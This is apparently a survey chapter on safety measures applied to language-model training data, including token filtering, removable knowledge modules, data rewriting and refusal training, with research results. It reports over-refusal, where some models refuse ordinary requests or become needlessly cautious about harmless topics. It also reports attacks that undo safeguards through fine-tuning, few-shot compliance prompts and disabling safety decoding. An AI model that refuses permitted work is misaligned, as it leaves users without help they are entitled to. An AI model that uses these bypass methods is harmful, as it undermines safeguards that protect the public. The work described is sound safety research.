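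Wang and colleagues also tried a harsher loss that penalises the model for giving a toxic token a high probability. In the example above, it would discourage "at" as well as "noon". The resulting model predicted harmless Reddit text worse than the one trained with masking, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 17.91 against 17.14. If a harmless word is marked as toxic by mistake, penalising it teaches the model to avoid ordinary language, whereas masking it only slightly reduces the model's training on that word.

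### Labelling medicine one token at a time

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain, which the model should not know, and biology as the main retain domain, which it should. They used these domains because the models they had the resources to train were too weak to show any dangerous ability. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not public health, psychiatry or childcare.

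Labelling documents is fairly easy, but nobody has a large stock of text with a medical label on each token. To make one, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another model's internal state as a combination of features. If $h$ is the state at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction and nearly all the strengths $a_i$ are zero. The few active features often correspond to something a person can name, such as "references to health and medical information".

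Rathi and Radford took an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and had versions of Claude describe its features and pick out the medical ones. About 600 remained after a quality check. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually strong there (four standard deviations above their average). They extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active, and repeated this until no more tokens were added. This was meant to catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", and not just the word "catheter".

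Running a model of that size over a whole pretraining corpus would cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. It combines two language models, one that reads forwards and one backwards, because the words that show whether "virus" is a medical term may come after it. The classifier has 224 million weights and reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on a larger general-purpose model.

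Rathi and Radford's document classifier scored even higher on its own task, at 0.941, but it filtered less well than the token classifier. They trained models with 521 million weights after removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens from the training data. Among models with the same loss on medical papers, those trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology papers than those trained with document filtering.

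### What a 7000-fold slowdown means

They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. To express how much better filtering worked in the larger ones, they used the compute slowdown, which compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one that predicts medical text equally well. Suppose training the filtered model takes an amount of computation $C_f$ and gives it a medical loss of $L$. If an unfiltered model reaches the same $L$ with only $C_b$, the slowdown is

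$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

For the largest model, replacing medical tokens with a marker produced a compute slowdown of over 7000 times, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. This means an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7000 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model does. The slowdown does not measure how much worse the filtered model is at medicine, or how much compute an attacker would need to restore what is missing.

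The 7000-fold slowdown is so large partly because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If the unfiltered loss is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute, a slowdown of $S$ corresponds to a loss $S^{\alpha}$ times as high. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, a 7000-fold slowdown means a loss about 56% higher. The 7000-fold figure is also uncertain, because an unfiltered model trained with so little compute would probably be smaller than any in the main series, so the calculation seems to extend the unfiltered curve beyond the measured points.

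Another problem is that the loss measures the probabilities a model gives to words, and token filtering acts directly on those probabilities. A model that never had to produce medical words will give them low probabilities even if it understands them. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this, so they also tested the largest models on questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and did not change their scores in other subjects.

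The models' written answers are more convincing evidence than the loss. Claude judged the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions to be correct 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model's (the paper gives both figures). When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masked loss gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it wrote about temperatures below freezing.

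Masking the loss on medical words removed less medical knowledge than replacing the words with markers. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers and measured how many tokens each needed to catch up with the unfiltered model. Compared with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject, the model trained with markers needed about 13 times as many tokens, the model with masked loss 3 times as many, and the document-filtered model 1.5 times as many. A model may learn something from masked words by reading them, which would explain why masking removed less than replacement.

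### Noisy labels and refusals

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Rathi and Radford flipped more labels at random and found that a small increase in an already low error rate made filtering much less effective. They compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold so that it deletes far more text. This can work because even a poor classifier removes a larger share of the medical text than of the harmless text, and a big enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. The approach takes a lot of compute, and the more aggressive filters made models of a given size worse at everything.

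Training the classifier on rougher labels did much less damage. When Rathi and Radford gave every token its document's label, the resulting token classifier was only slightly worse as a filter. Document labels are therefore useful to a developer who has no autoencoder with features for the subject she wants to remove.

Filtering might also make it harder to teach a model to refuse questions on the filtered subject, since the model has to recognise a subject it knows little about. To check this, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with markers refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with masked loss refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one.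 The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

The proposed explanation, that the model learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar tokens, also implies that it will have trouble telling unfamiliar subjects apart. Small token-filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble getting it to refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer questions about another.

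### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Instead of hiding the sensitive text, a developer can let the model learn from it and control where the knowledge goes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It needs only document labels. Before training, they reserve a small part of every layer for the forget domain, and then treat the documents according to their labels:

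- On a document labelled as forget data, the whole model makes predictions, but training changes only the reserved weights. It does this by setting the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights) to zero everywhere else.
- On a document that clearly belongs to the retain domain, they switch the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- On everything else, training proceeds as usual.

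After training they set the reserved weights to zero, which should delete the knowledge stored there.

The method handles documents that the classifier misses better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, an unlabelled document on the same subject tends to use and update them too. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a 64-million-weight model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the forget domain. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled number. Filtering would have left all 144 million in the training data. This leakage shrank as they increased the model size from 8 to 64 million weights.

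English and Spanish are easy to tell apart, so the second test is more informative. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. Because articles labelled as medicine or chemistry can also contain a lot of biology, they compared SGTM with both a weak filter that deleted only biology articles and a strict one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environment.

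The table shows each slowdown as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means that an unfiltered model would need only 5% of the compute to match the filtered one, which is a 20-fold slowdown. A negative penalty is an improvement.

| | Biology (forget) | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

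SGTM removed the most biology and did less harm to the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. The weak filter did far less harm than either. Both filters improved general knowledge because the model used the saved compute to train on other articles. Shilov and colleagues say that SGTM forgets more biology for any given loss on the retained subjects. That is a good reason to use it if the last few points of forgetting matter, but otherwise the weak filter looks like the better choice.

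SGTM is much more robust to tampering than unlearning after training, and about as robust as ordinary filtering. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on text that was half biology until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 13 million biology tokens for the model treated with RMU and 92 million for the SGTM model, about seven times as many. The strict filter also took 92 million, and the weak one 85 million.

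A developer could also keep the reserved weights switched on for trusted users. The standard version of SGTM is poorly suited to this, because the model learned biology very inefficiently even with those weights in place (an 85% penalty). *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea further by giving each sensitive subject its own small module. With four modules, one training run produces sixteen possible combinations of knowledge.

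Roland and colleagues also used more realistic subjects, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and trained models with up to 5 billion weights. With accurate labels, deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering out its data. When they withheld half of the labels, deleting the module worked better than filtering. That comparison is somewhat unfair because they treated all the unlabelled text as harmless when filtering. A real developer would train a classifier on the labelled half and run it on the rest.

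### What medicine and Wikipedia cannot stand in for

Medicine and biology use quite different vocabularies, and Rathi and Radford's definition counts all of virology as material to remove. A developer worried about biological weapons would have to separate harmful from harmless texts within virology, where both use the same words and token labels may be much less accurate. Telephone fraud is even harder to label because it shares its vocabulary with ordinary banking, so a model cannot learn to refuse questions about it by detecting unfamiliar tokens.

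The subjects in these experiments are also common. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia tokens, which Shilov and colleagues think is probably more than the share of dangerous material in real training data. Rarer material gives a model less to learn from, but a larger model may need fewer examples, so it could learn the material from a handful of missed documents.

The labels came from models much more capable than the ones being trained. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 to help label data for a model with 1.8 billion weights. A company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to label its data, so it may have to rely on labels from experts or a weaker model.

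Predicting text about a subject is also different from being able to use that knowledge. Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, because their models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge, and the main results of Roland and colleagues are also converted from loss. Rathi and Radford's exam questions test more than prediction, but a medical exam doesn't test whether somebody could carry out a long laboratory project with the model's help. Some of the skills needed for such a project, like planning and finding faults, come from text that no medical or biological filter would flag.

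### Names, addresses and other personal data

Personal data seems like an ideal case for fine removal, because a name or address is a short string in a text that is otherwise harmless. The developer can delete it, put a placeholder such as "NAME" in its place, or substitute a realistic false value. (She could also generalise it, which is the anonymization technique that fuzzification borrows.)

Deleting personal details from training data protects the people they belong to, but it can expose others. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that removing some email addresses from the training data could make others extractable for the first time. A developer who deletes data at one person's request should therefore test whether other people's data can be extracted from the retrained model.

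Placeholders keep the sentence intact but make the text unnatural. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports that programs for finding names do poorly on normal text if they were trained on text with placeholders. Substitute values avoid this problem, provided the same person keeps the same false name throughout a document.

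In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) compared these treatments on 5,000 artificial medical records. They added 100 records, each containing the name of an invented drug, and repeated some up to 64 times. They then fine-tuned two open models and measured how easily each could predict the drug's name, either from the start of the record or from a question about the patient. A model that could easily predict the name had memorised the record.

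Placeholders hardly helped, because the tool that inserted them looked for names, addresses and similar identifiers and left the drug names in place. The models leaked those drug names about as much as models trained on the untreated records. Asking a language model to paraphrase each record worked better, and also telling it to replace any rare detail with a plausible false one gave the best balance between privacy and quality. Differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can change the weights and adds random noise, also kept leakage low but made the models noticeably worse.

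Zhao and colleagues also tested a form of loss masking that leaves about a quarter of the tokens out of the loss. A fixed rule chooses these tokens, whether or not they are sensitive. The models still predicted medical records well, but they leaked a lot of sensitive information. Because the rule didn't target sensitive details, this result is weak evidence about how well masking would work if those details were accurately labeled.

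The test probably overstates how well the instruction to replace rare details works. An invented drug name is about as rare as a word can be, and a rewriting model should spot it more easily than an unusual combination of age, job and illness that identifies a real patient. The quality measure is also narrow, because it only covers how well a model predicts more artificial records from the same generator. In the paper's example of a rewritten record, the rewriting model replaces the invented drug with imatinib, a cancer medicine, although the patient's only listed problems are high blood pressure and tooth decay. Enough substitutions like that could teach a model false medical information, and the quality measure might not detect it.

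## Rewriting harmful text for pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues had language models rewrite most harmful web text instead of deleting it, to preserve what was useful in it. They then trained a new model on the rewritten text, along with refusals, moral lessons and unsafe text marked with a warning token.

### Scoring documents from 0 to 5

The method starts by giving every document a harm score, which determines how the document is treated. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored a sample of web pages and gave each page the score of its most harmful part.

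| Score | Examples of content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for any audience | Kept as it is |
| 1 | Mild swearing, a mention of alcohol | Rewritten |
| 2 | Minor insults, mild medical or financial advice, a brief mention of politics or religion | Rewritten |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, a mention of weapons or self-harm without details | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to illegal activities | Turned into a refusal dialogue, then into a moral lesson |
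| 5 | Threats, instructions for crimes, other people's private data | Turned into a refusal dialogue, then into a moral lesson |

This scale mostly measures whether a text is suitable for a general audience that includes children. A dry virology paper could score 0 even if it contained the kind of knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out in *Deep Ignorance*, while a harmless news story about an election would probably score 2.

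To score the whole corpus, Maini and colleagues used two cheaper classifiers. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model that followed the same written scale. The other was a small text classifier with 137 million weights, which they had trained on scored examples. They gave each document $x$ the higher of the two scores:

$$s(x) = \max\big(s_{\text{Qwen}}(x),\; s_{\text{small}}(x)\big).$$

Each document was given the higher of the two classifiers' scores, so it counted as safe only if both gave it 0. Using the higher score finds more unsafe text, as the table of recall shows. The recall figures were calculated by treating GPT-4o-mini's scores as correct.

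| Classifier | Recall for scores of 1 or more | Recall for scores of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of the two | 95% | 75% |

The combination still scored a quarter of the more harmful documents below 3. It also scored many harmless documents above 0. Maini and colleagues accepted this because they cared most about keeping unsafe text out of the safe set.

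### Turning harmful text into lessons and refusals

For documents with scores of 1 to 3, a program picked one of several templates at random and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the text to fit it. Besides the podcasts, textbook chapters and family conversations mentioned earlier, the templates cover inspirational talks and scripts for children's videos. All of them describe the topic as sensitive and the audience as middle-school age. Most also include instructions to keep the core ideas and to explain, next to each sensitive idea, why it is sensitive. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, has over 100 billion tokens.

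Finding instructions that preserved the content took several attempts. With an early prompt for a summary without explicit details, the model often skipped critical information. With a prompt for a rephrased version with a disclaimer, the output was sometimes too long and still left out key points. A prompt for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked best.

Maini and colleagues turned the documents with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and called this dataset RefuseWeb. To make the dialogues more varied, they replaced the speaker labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations, such as "student" and "teacher". Llama then turned the dialogues into moral-education articles written like ordinary web pages, following instructions to focus on the ethical principle instead of the request. After two rewrites by a language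 model, an article based on the telephone-fraud post might explain why it is wrong to exploit someone's fear but say little about bank codes.

### The warning token and SafeBeam

Maini and colleagues also marked unsafe text with a special token that means the surrounding content may be unsafe. They inserted it at random positions, only in unsafe text, until it made up 5% of the sequence. That is about a hundred copies of the token in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the length given in locuslab's model card, *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. The model learns to give this token a high probability when the text so far is unsafe.

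A decoding method called SafeBeam uses that probability to steer the model's output. (Decoding means choosing the output from the model's probabilities.) It is a version of beam search, which builds several candidate outputs in parallel and keeps the most probable ones after each token. SafeBeam adds a check for the warning token:

1. Extend each candidate with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended candidate, compute the probability that the warning token would come next.
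3. Discard the half of the candidates for which this probability is highest.
4. Keep the most probable of the rest, and repeat.

For example, suppose the model must continue the sentence "To get the code, the caller should" and keeps two candidates at each step. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability of a warning after it | Ordinary beam search | SafeBeam |
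|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretend | 0.40 | 0.30 | Keeps it | Discards it |
| threaten | 0.25 | 0.35 | Keeps it | Discards it |
| be | 0.10 | 0.08 | Discards it | Keeps it |
| hang | 0.06 | 0.02 | Discards it | Keeps it |

SafeBeam discards half of the candidates at every step, even when none are dangerous. When answering a harmless question, it could discard the best wording because of a tiny difference in warning probability. It also requires extra computation to look one token ahead for every candidate. Anyone who downloads the model can turn SafeBeam off by using ordinary decoding.

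The warning token also requires the developer to leave unsafe text in the training data. The token can help a model recognise and avoid such text, but it is a poor choice if the aim is to keep the model from learning the text's content.

### How much each treatment helped

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights, following the recipe for SmolLM2, a family of small open models. The training text included educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks, and totaled 600 billion tokens according to the model card. The researchers then trained every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so even the model pretrained on raw data had ordinary safety training.

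Finally, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them with harmful requests from four public test sets. The attack success rate (ASR) after this step shows how well the safety training survives harmless fine-tuning. Starting with the rewrites, each row in the table adds a treatment to those in the row above.

| Pretraining data | ASR after GSM8K | Change from the row above |
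|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewrites | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% or 20.0% | −2.1 or −5.1 |
| Plus warning token, with SafeBeam | 8.3% | −14.7 or −11.7 |

The moral-education row has two figures because Maini and colleagues give 20.0% in their text and 23.0% in two separate charts, so the lower figure is probably a mistake. Maini and colleagues say that moral education brought the largest gain, but it brought the smallest with either figure. It might have helped more if the model had not already trained on refusals.

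The last row combines changes to the data and to decoding. Its contribution is easier to see in the results for the three main versions at each stage of training.

| Version | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

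In models fine-tuned on GSM8K, safety pretraining with ordinary decoding accounts for 15.8 points of the headline reduction from 38.8% to about 8%, and switching to SafeBeam accounts for the other 14.7. So nearly half of the reduction depends on a decoding method that an attacker with the weights doesn't have to use.

It is less clear whether decoding accounts for all of the 14.7 points. If the model in the middle row was also trained with the warning token, the whole difference comes from SafeBeam. But its 23.0% matches the ablation model that had no warning token, so training with the token may have contributed too. Beam search alone might also produce less harmful output than random sampling. Testing one tagged model with sampling, ordinary beam search and SafeBeam would separate these effects. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) at least reports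 sampling and SafeBeam separately.

Maini and colleagues also compared their tagged model with one that saw the warning token only during instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the attack success rate was about 8% for the tagged model and 30% for the other. They conclude that developers should introduce the token during pretraining. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the second model had standard pretraining and so apparently also lacked the rewrites, refusals and moral lessons.

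Safety pretraining helps models that have had no safety training yet, or that someone has fine-tuned afterwards. Before fine-tuning on GSM8K, instruction tuning had already brought the standard model's rate down to 1.6%, leaving almost nothing for safety pretraining to improve. Even where safety pretraining helps, it offers only partial protection. Maini and colleagues call the increase after GSM8K marginal for their models, but with ordinary decoding the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%.

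### Why the cleanest data gave the worst result

The model trained only on the safest documents complied with more harmful requests than the model trained on raw data. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them. This is plausible, and experiments by Wang and colleagues partly support it. Their model trained on none of the toxic Reddit text was the worst at recognising toxicity, though it also wrote the least toxic text.

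"Never seen" is also too strong, because the classifiers miss about 5% of unsafe documents and instruction tuning exposed every model to harmful requests. The raw-data model had seen plenty of unsafe text but did worse than the model trained on safe documents and rewrites, so exposure to unsafe text can't be enough by itself. The improvement may have come from explanations of the harm, or simply from more text about sensitive subjects.

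There are several other possible explanations for the 43.8%:

- **Less text.** Deleting documents leaves less distinct material to train on. The filtered model's average benchmark score hardly changed, which suggests that any general damage was small, but its refusals could still have become more fragile.
- **Less variety.** The filter removed far more than dangerous material, including politics, religion, romance and amateur advice. Much of the writing in which people argue, warn each other or say no is probably on such subjects.
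- **Learning the wrong lesson from safe text.** A model can learn from harmless examples that it should help whenever somebody asks, then do the same for a harmful request. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) studies this kind of generalisation in an artificial environment, and reports that neither filtering nor rewriting prevents it as well as regular safety reflections do.
- **More competent answers.** The judge was instructed to count an output as harmful only if it was unambiguous and more than minimal. A model that writes clearer answers could therefore score worse even if it is no more willing to help.
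- **Chance.** The difference is 5 points, and another training run might have given a different result.

Lost variety seems the strongest of these alternative explanations, because the rewrites restored the missing subjects and the ASR fell by 10 points. But the rewrites also restored volume and added explanations of harm, so the drop fits several explanations equally well. Better controls would be to delete the same amount of text at random, as Choi and colleagues did when testing SAFT, or to add harmless text on the missing subjects without moral commentary, but the ablation included neither.

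O'Brien and colleagues doubt that Maini and colleagues' explanation extends from propensities to precise scientific knowledge. To examine the difference, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, a baseline and a filtered one. They fine-tuned each for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. They also tried few-shot prompts, which show the model examples of compliance before a new request. A judge then graded the responses to 250 other harmful requests on whether the model tried to help and whether the help was good.

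Filtering hardly helped against fine-tuning and made few-shot prompts more effective. Both models were fairly resistant to two attacks, one that optimises the prompt and one that optimises the model's internal states. Circuit breaking was effective in both.

These results provide little evidence about rewriting, because O'Brien and colleagues describe the second model only as trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It is unclear whether it also trained on the rewrites. The results suggest that GSM8K is not a hard enough test on its own, since a person who wants harmful help can put examples of compliance in the prompt.

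### Benchmark scores and over-refusal

In their NeurIPS abstract, Maini and colleagues report a reduction in attack success "with no performance degradation on general tasks". The table gives the percentages of correct answers on which they base this claim.

| Test | Raw data | Score 0 only | Plus rewrites | Plus refusals and moral education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 45.1 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 45.8 |
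| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 76.0 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 18.8 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 77.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 35.2 | 34.6 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 57.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 60.6 |
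| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 27.4 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| Average | 42.8 | 42.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |

The averages are almost the same, but some tests were so hard for these models that the scores are not very informative. Guessing would score 20% on CommonsenseQA and 25% on MMLU, so the score of a model that does little better than guessing can hardly fall. On GSM8K, adding the refusals and moral education reduced the score from 7.7% to 4.7%. That drop might be an early sign of damage to mathematical reasoning, or just noise in scores this low.

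TriviaQA matters most for the argument for rewriting because it tests factual recall. The model trained on safe documents alone scored 0.6 points lower than the model trained on raw data, and adding the rewrites widened the gap to 2.2 points. If the main benefit of rewriting is that it preserves facts, adding the rewrites should have raised the score. The trivia questions may not cover the facts in the rewritten documents, so this doesn't prove that the rewriter dropped them. But the benchmark results don't support the claim that rewriting preserves more knowledge than deletion.

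The table also has no results for the model with the warning token, so Maini and colleagues combine an attack success rate of about 8% with benchmark scores from models that lack one of the treatments that produced it. They would need to run the same tests on the model with the token and check its written answers with SafeBeam switched on, since multiple-choice tests usually compare probabilities without having the model write anything.

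Maini and colleagues also contradict themselves on over-refusal. They report modest harm to helpfulness in the introduction but find no apparent harm in the results. They tested 300 harmless requests from PHTest, a set of prompts that look harmful, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The safety-pretrained model does better in their chart, but the chart has no separate bar for SafeBeam, where an increase in over-refusal would be most expected. The sample is also small. If each model refused about 20% of the requests, the difference between them would have a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points, enough to hide a modest effect.

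### What rewriting leaves in

Under the templates, the rewriter must keep the core ideas and remove whatever is harmful. These instructions conflict if an idea is itself dangerous. This probably doesn't matter most of the time, because a text with a score of 3 or below should contain no detailed instructions for a crime, and texts with higher scores become refusals. But the classifiers gave a quarter of the documents in the top three categories a score below 3, so the rewriter will sometimes receive material that should have been handled differently.

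Maini and colleagues measured the danger left in their data by counting harmful phrases, such as "credit card fraud" and "nerve agent". Rewriting made these phrases much less common, though they didn't want the count to reach zero because explaining a harmful subject requires naming it. Phrase counts can't show whether dangerous facts remain. A rewrite could describe a nerve agent without using that phrase, or use it only to tell children that such weapons are terrible. The experiments tested the model's behaviour but included no test of dangerous knowledge, such as WMDP, so they provide hardly any evidence about whether the model lacks that knowledge.

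Even a good rewrite would probably leave the telephone-fraud post fairly dangerous, because the teacher's script in the earlier example still contains most of the plan.

O'Brien and colleagues tried and failed to train a model on false biology, which suggests another way for knowledge to survive. They had Claude rewrite scientific papers in two ways. In the weak version, it replaced names, numbers and technical terms with plausible errors, and sometimes invented words. In the strong version, it kept the subject but replaced the content with high-school cell biology, so a passage about anthrax might become jumbled text about chromosomes and red blood cells.

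During adversarial fine-tuning, the models trained on these papers seemed to learn the real material slightly more slowly, at least on multiple-choice questions. But O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary of biology was enough to raise some of the scores. If so, a rewrite that removes every operating detail might still leave a model more familiar with a dangerous subject than deletion would. Nobody has yet compared rewriting with deletion on such a test.

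Anthropic had earlier reported some success in changing a model's beliefs with synthetic documents, so the method can work at a smaller scale. The errors in the false biology papers were inconsistent with each other, whereas the rewrites in SafeWeb all express much the same attitude to harm. A model can probably learn one attitude from millions of documents more easily than it can learn a consistent but false version of virology.

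O'Brien and colleagues tried a related idea on the models from *Safety Pretraining*. They had Claude rewrite compliant answers to harmful requests so that the instructions wouldn't work, for instance by listing the wrong ingredients for a bomb, and then fine-tuned the models on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuning largely failed to protect the models from attacks.

### Rewriter errors and uniform style

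Even the example Maini and colleagues chose to illustrate rewriting contains errors. The original is a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. It says that two of the Black victims are still hanging while a third is on the ground, and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the published excerpt of the rewrite, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of American history, often connected to racism.

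The printed conversation leaves out the place, the year, the number of victims and the trade in souvenirs, which is perhaps the most informative fact in the caption. It also adds the trees, which the caption doesn't mention. The moral explanation is reasonable, and some of the missing facts may appear later in the conversation. But a model trained on many such texts could learn more about how to feel about history than about what happened.

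Maini and colleagues did not report how often the rewriter omits or invents facts, and checking this over 100 billion tokens would be hard. When Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite medical records, an invented drug became a real cancer medicine, which points to the same risk. Invented facts are harder to notice than omissions because they read like the rest of the text. A developer could have a second model compare a sample of rewrites with their originals and list every fact that appears in only one version.

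The choice of rewriter may add to the problem. When Maini and colleagues tested models as harm classifiers, the Llama models, including Llama 3.1 8B, often gave harmless documents a 4 or 5. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, apparently because it opened with a joke about the Earth burning up. Its output listed self-harm and radiation exposure as the reason. Maini and colleagues chose Qwen for scoring but kept Llama 3.1 8B for rewriting.

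False positives are more harmful when the next step is rewriting. If the classifiers wrongly flag an article about gardening, the rewriter receives a template that labels gardening a sensitive topic and includes an instruction to add warnings. The model then trains on text that presents an ordinary subject as dangerous, which could teach it to respond cautiously to harmless questions. This may be one source of the over-refusal that Maini and colleagues mention in their introduction.

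The style of the rewrites is another concern. If the model trained on the whole of SafeWeb once, about a sixth of its 600 billion training tokens would be gentle explanations for middle-school children. Using several templates varies the format but not the tone or reading level, so an adult who asks about the history of chemical weapons might get an answer written for a twelve-year-old. The over-refusal test would not detect this, because the judge's top category covers any relevant attempt to help, however patronising.

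## Training on refusals, and what it costs in reasoning

RefuseWeb put refusals into pretraining, but most refusal training happens during fine-tuning and takes very little data. A thousand examples can turn a reasoning model that answers most harmful requests into one that answers almost none, but they can also nearly halve its score on a mathematics test. The size of the drop seems to depend mainly on the reasoning that the examples include between the request and the refusal.

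### What each part of an example teaches

To build a refusal set, a developer usually collects harmful requests from public datasets, has a strong model write the responses, and filters the results with a judge. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from such a set. (This is a different Wang from the one who trained OLMo on toxic Reddit text.) A user who wants to threaten some witnesses asks where they live or work. The model's reasoning trace cites its harassment policy, under which it should refuse, and rules out suggesting an alternative. The model declines in one sentence and then explains that threatening people is harmful.

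The parts of an example teach different things:

- The request is only context. The loss in STAR-1 leaves it out, so the model learns when to refuse without practising how to write harmful requests.
- The trace teaches the model what to consider before it answers, and also how long to spend considering it.
- The refusal sentence is nearly the same in every example, which makes it the easiest part to learn.
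- The reasons vary with the request, so the model can only predict them well by working out what is wrong with this particular one.
- The alternative, if there is one, teaches the model to look for a harmless need behind the request.

### The safety tax

Huang and colleagues measured how much reasoning ability s1.1-32B loses from such training. Other researchers had made this reasoning model by fine-tuning the chat model Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions to hard problems. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it further with five passes over 1,000 refusal examples. One version used their own dataset, DirectRefusal, in which every reasoning trace reads "I should not answer this question!" The other used 1,000 harmful requests from SafeChain (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset whose traces run to several paragraphs and vary by request.

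The harmful score in the table is the attack success rate (ASR) on 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails collection. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B (after reasoning training) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B plus DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
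| s1.1-32B plus SafeChain sample | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training raised the harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4. This looks like another case of benign fine-tuning weakening earlier safety training. Training on DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points. The model ended up below Qwen-32B-instruct on all three tests, so it lost more accuracy than it had gained from reasoning training. Training on the SafeChain sample lowered reasoning accuracy by 7.1 points and removed about half of the harmful answers.

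The safety comparison is a little unfair to SafeChain, because the requests in DirectRefusal come from BeaverTails, like the test questions. Some of what Huang and colleagues count as harmful is also quite mild. In their example, a user asks for the "f word" in Spanish. The reasoning model found it after more than 700 words of thought. The model trained on SafeChain wrongly concluded that there wasn't one, but listed other swear words. The judge flagged both answers as offensive. The model trained on DirectRefusal declined, which improves its harmful score but could be over-refusal if the user is learning Spanish. Huang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

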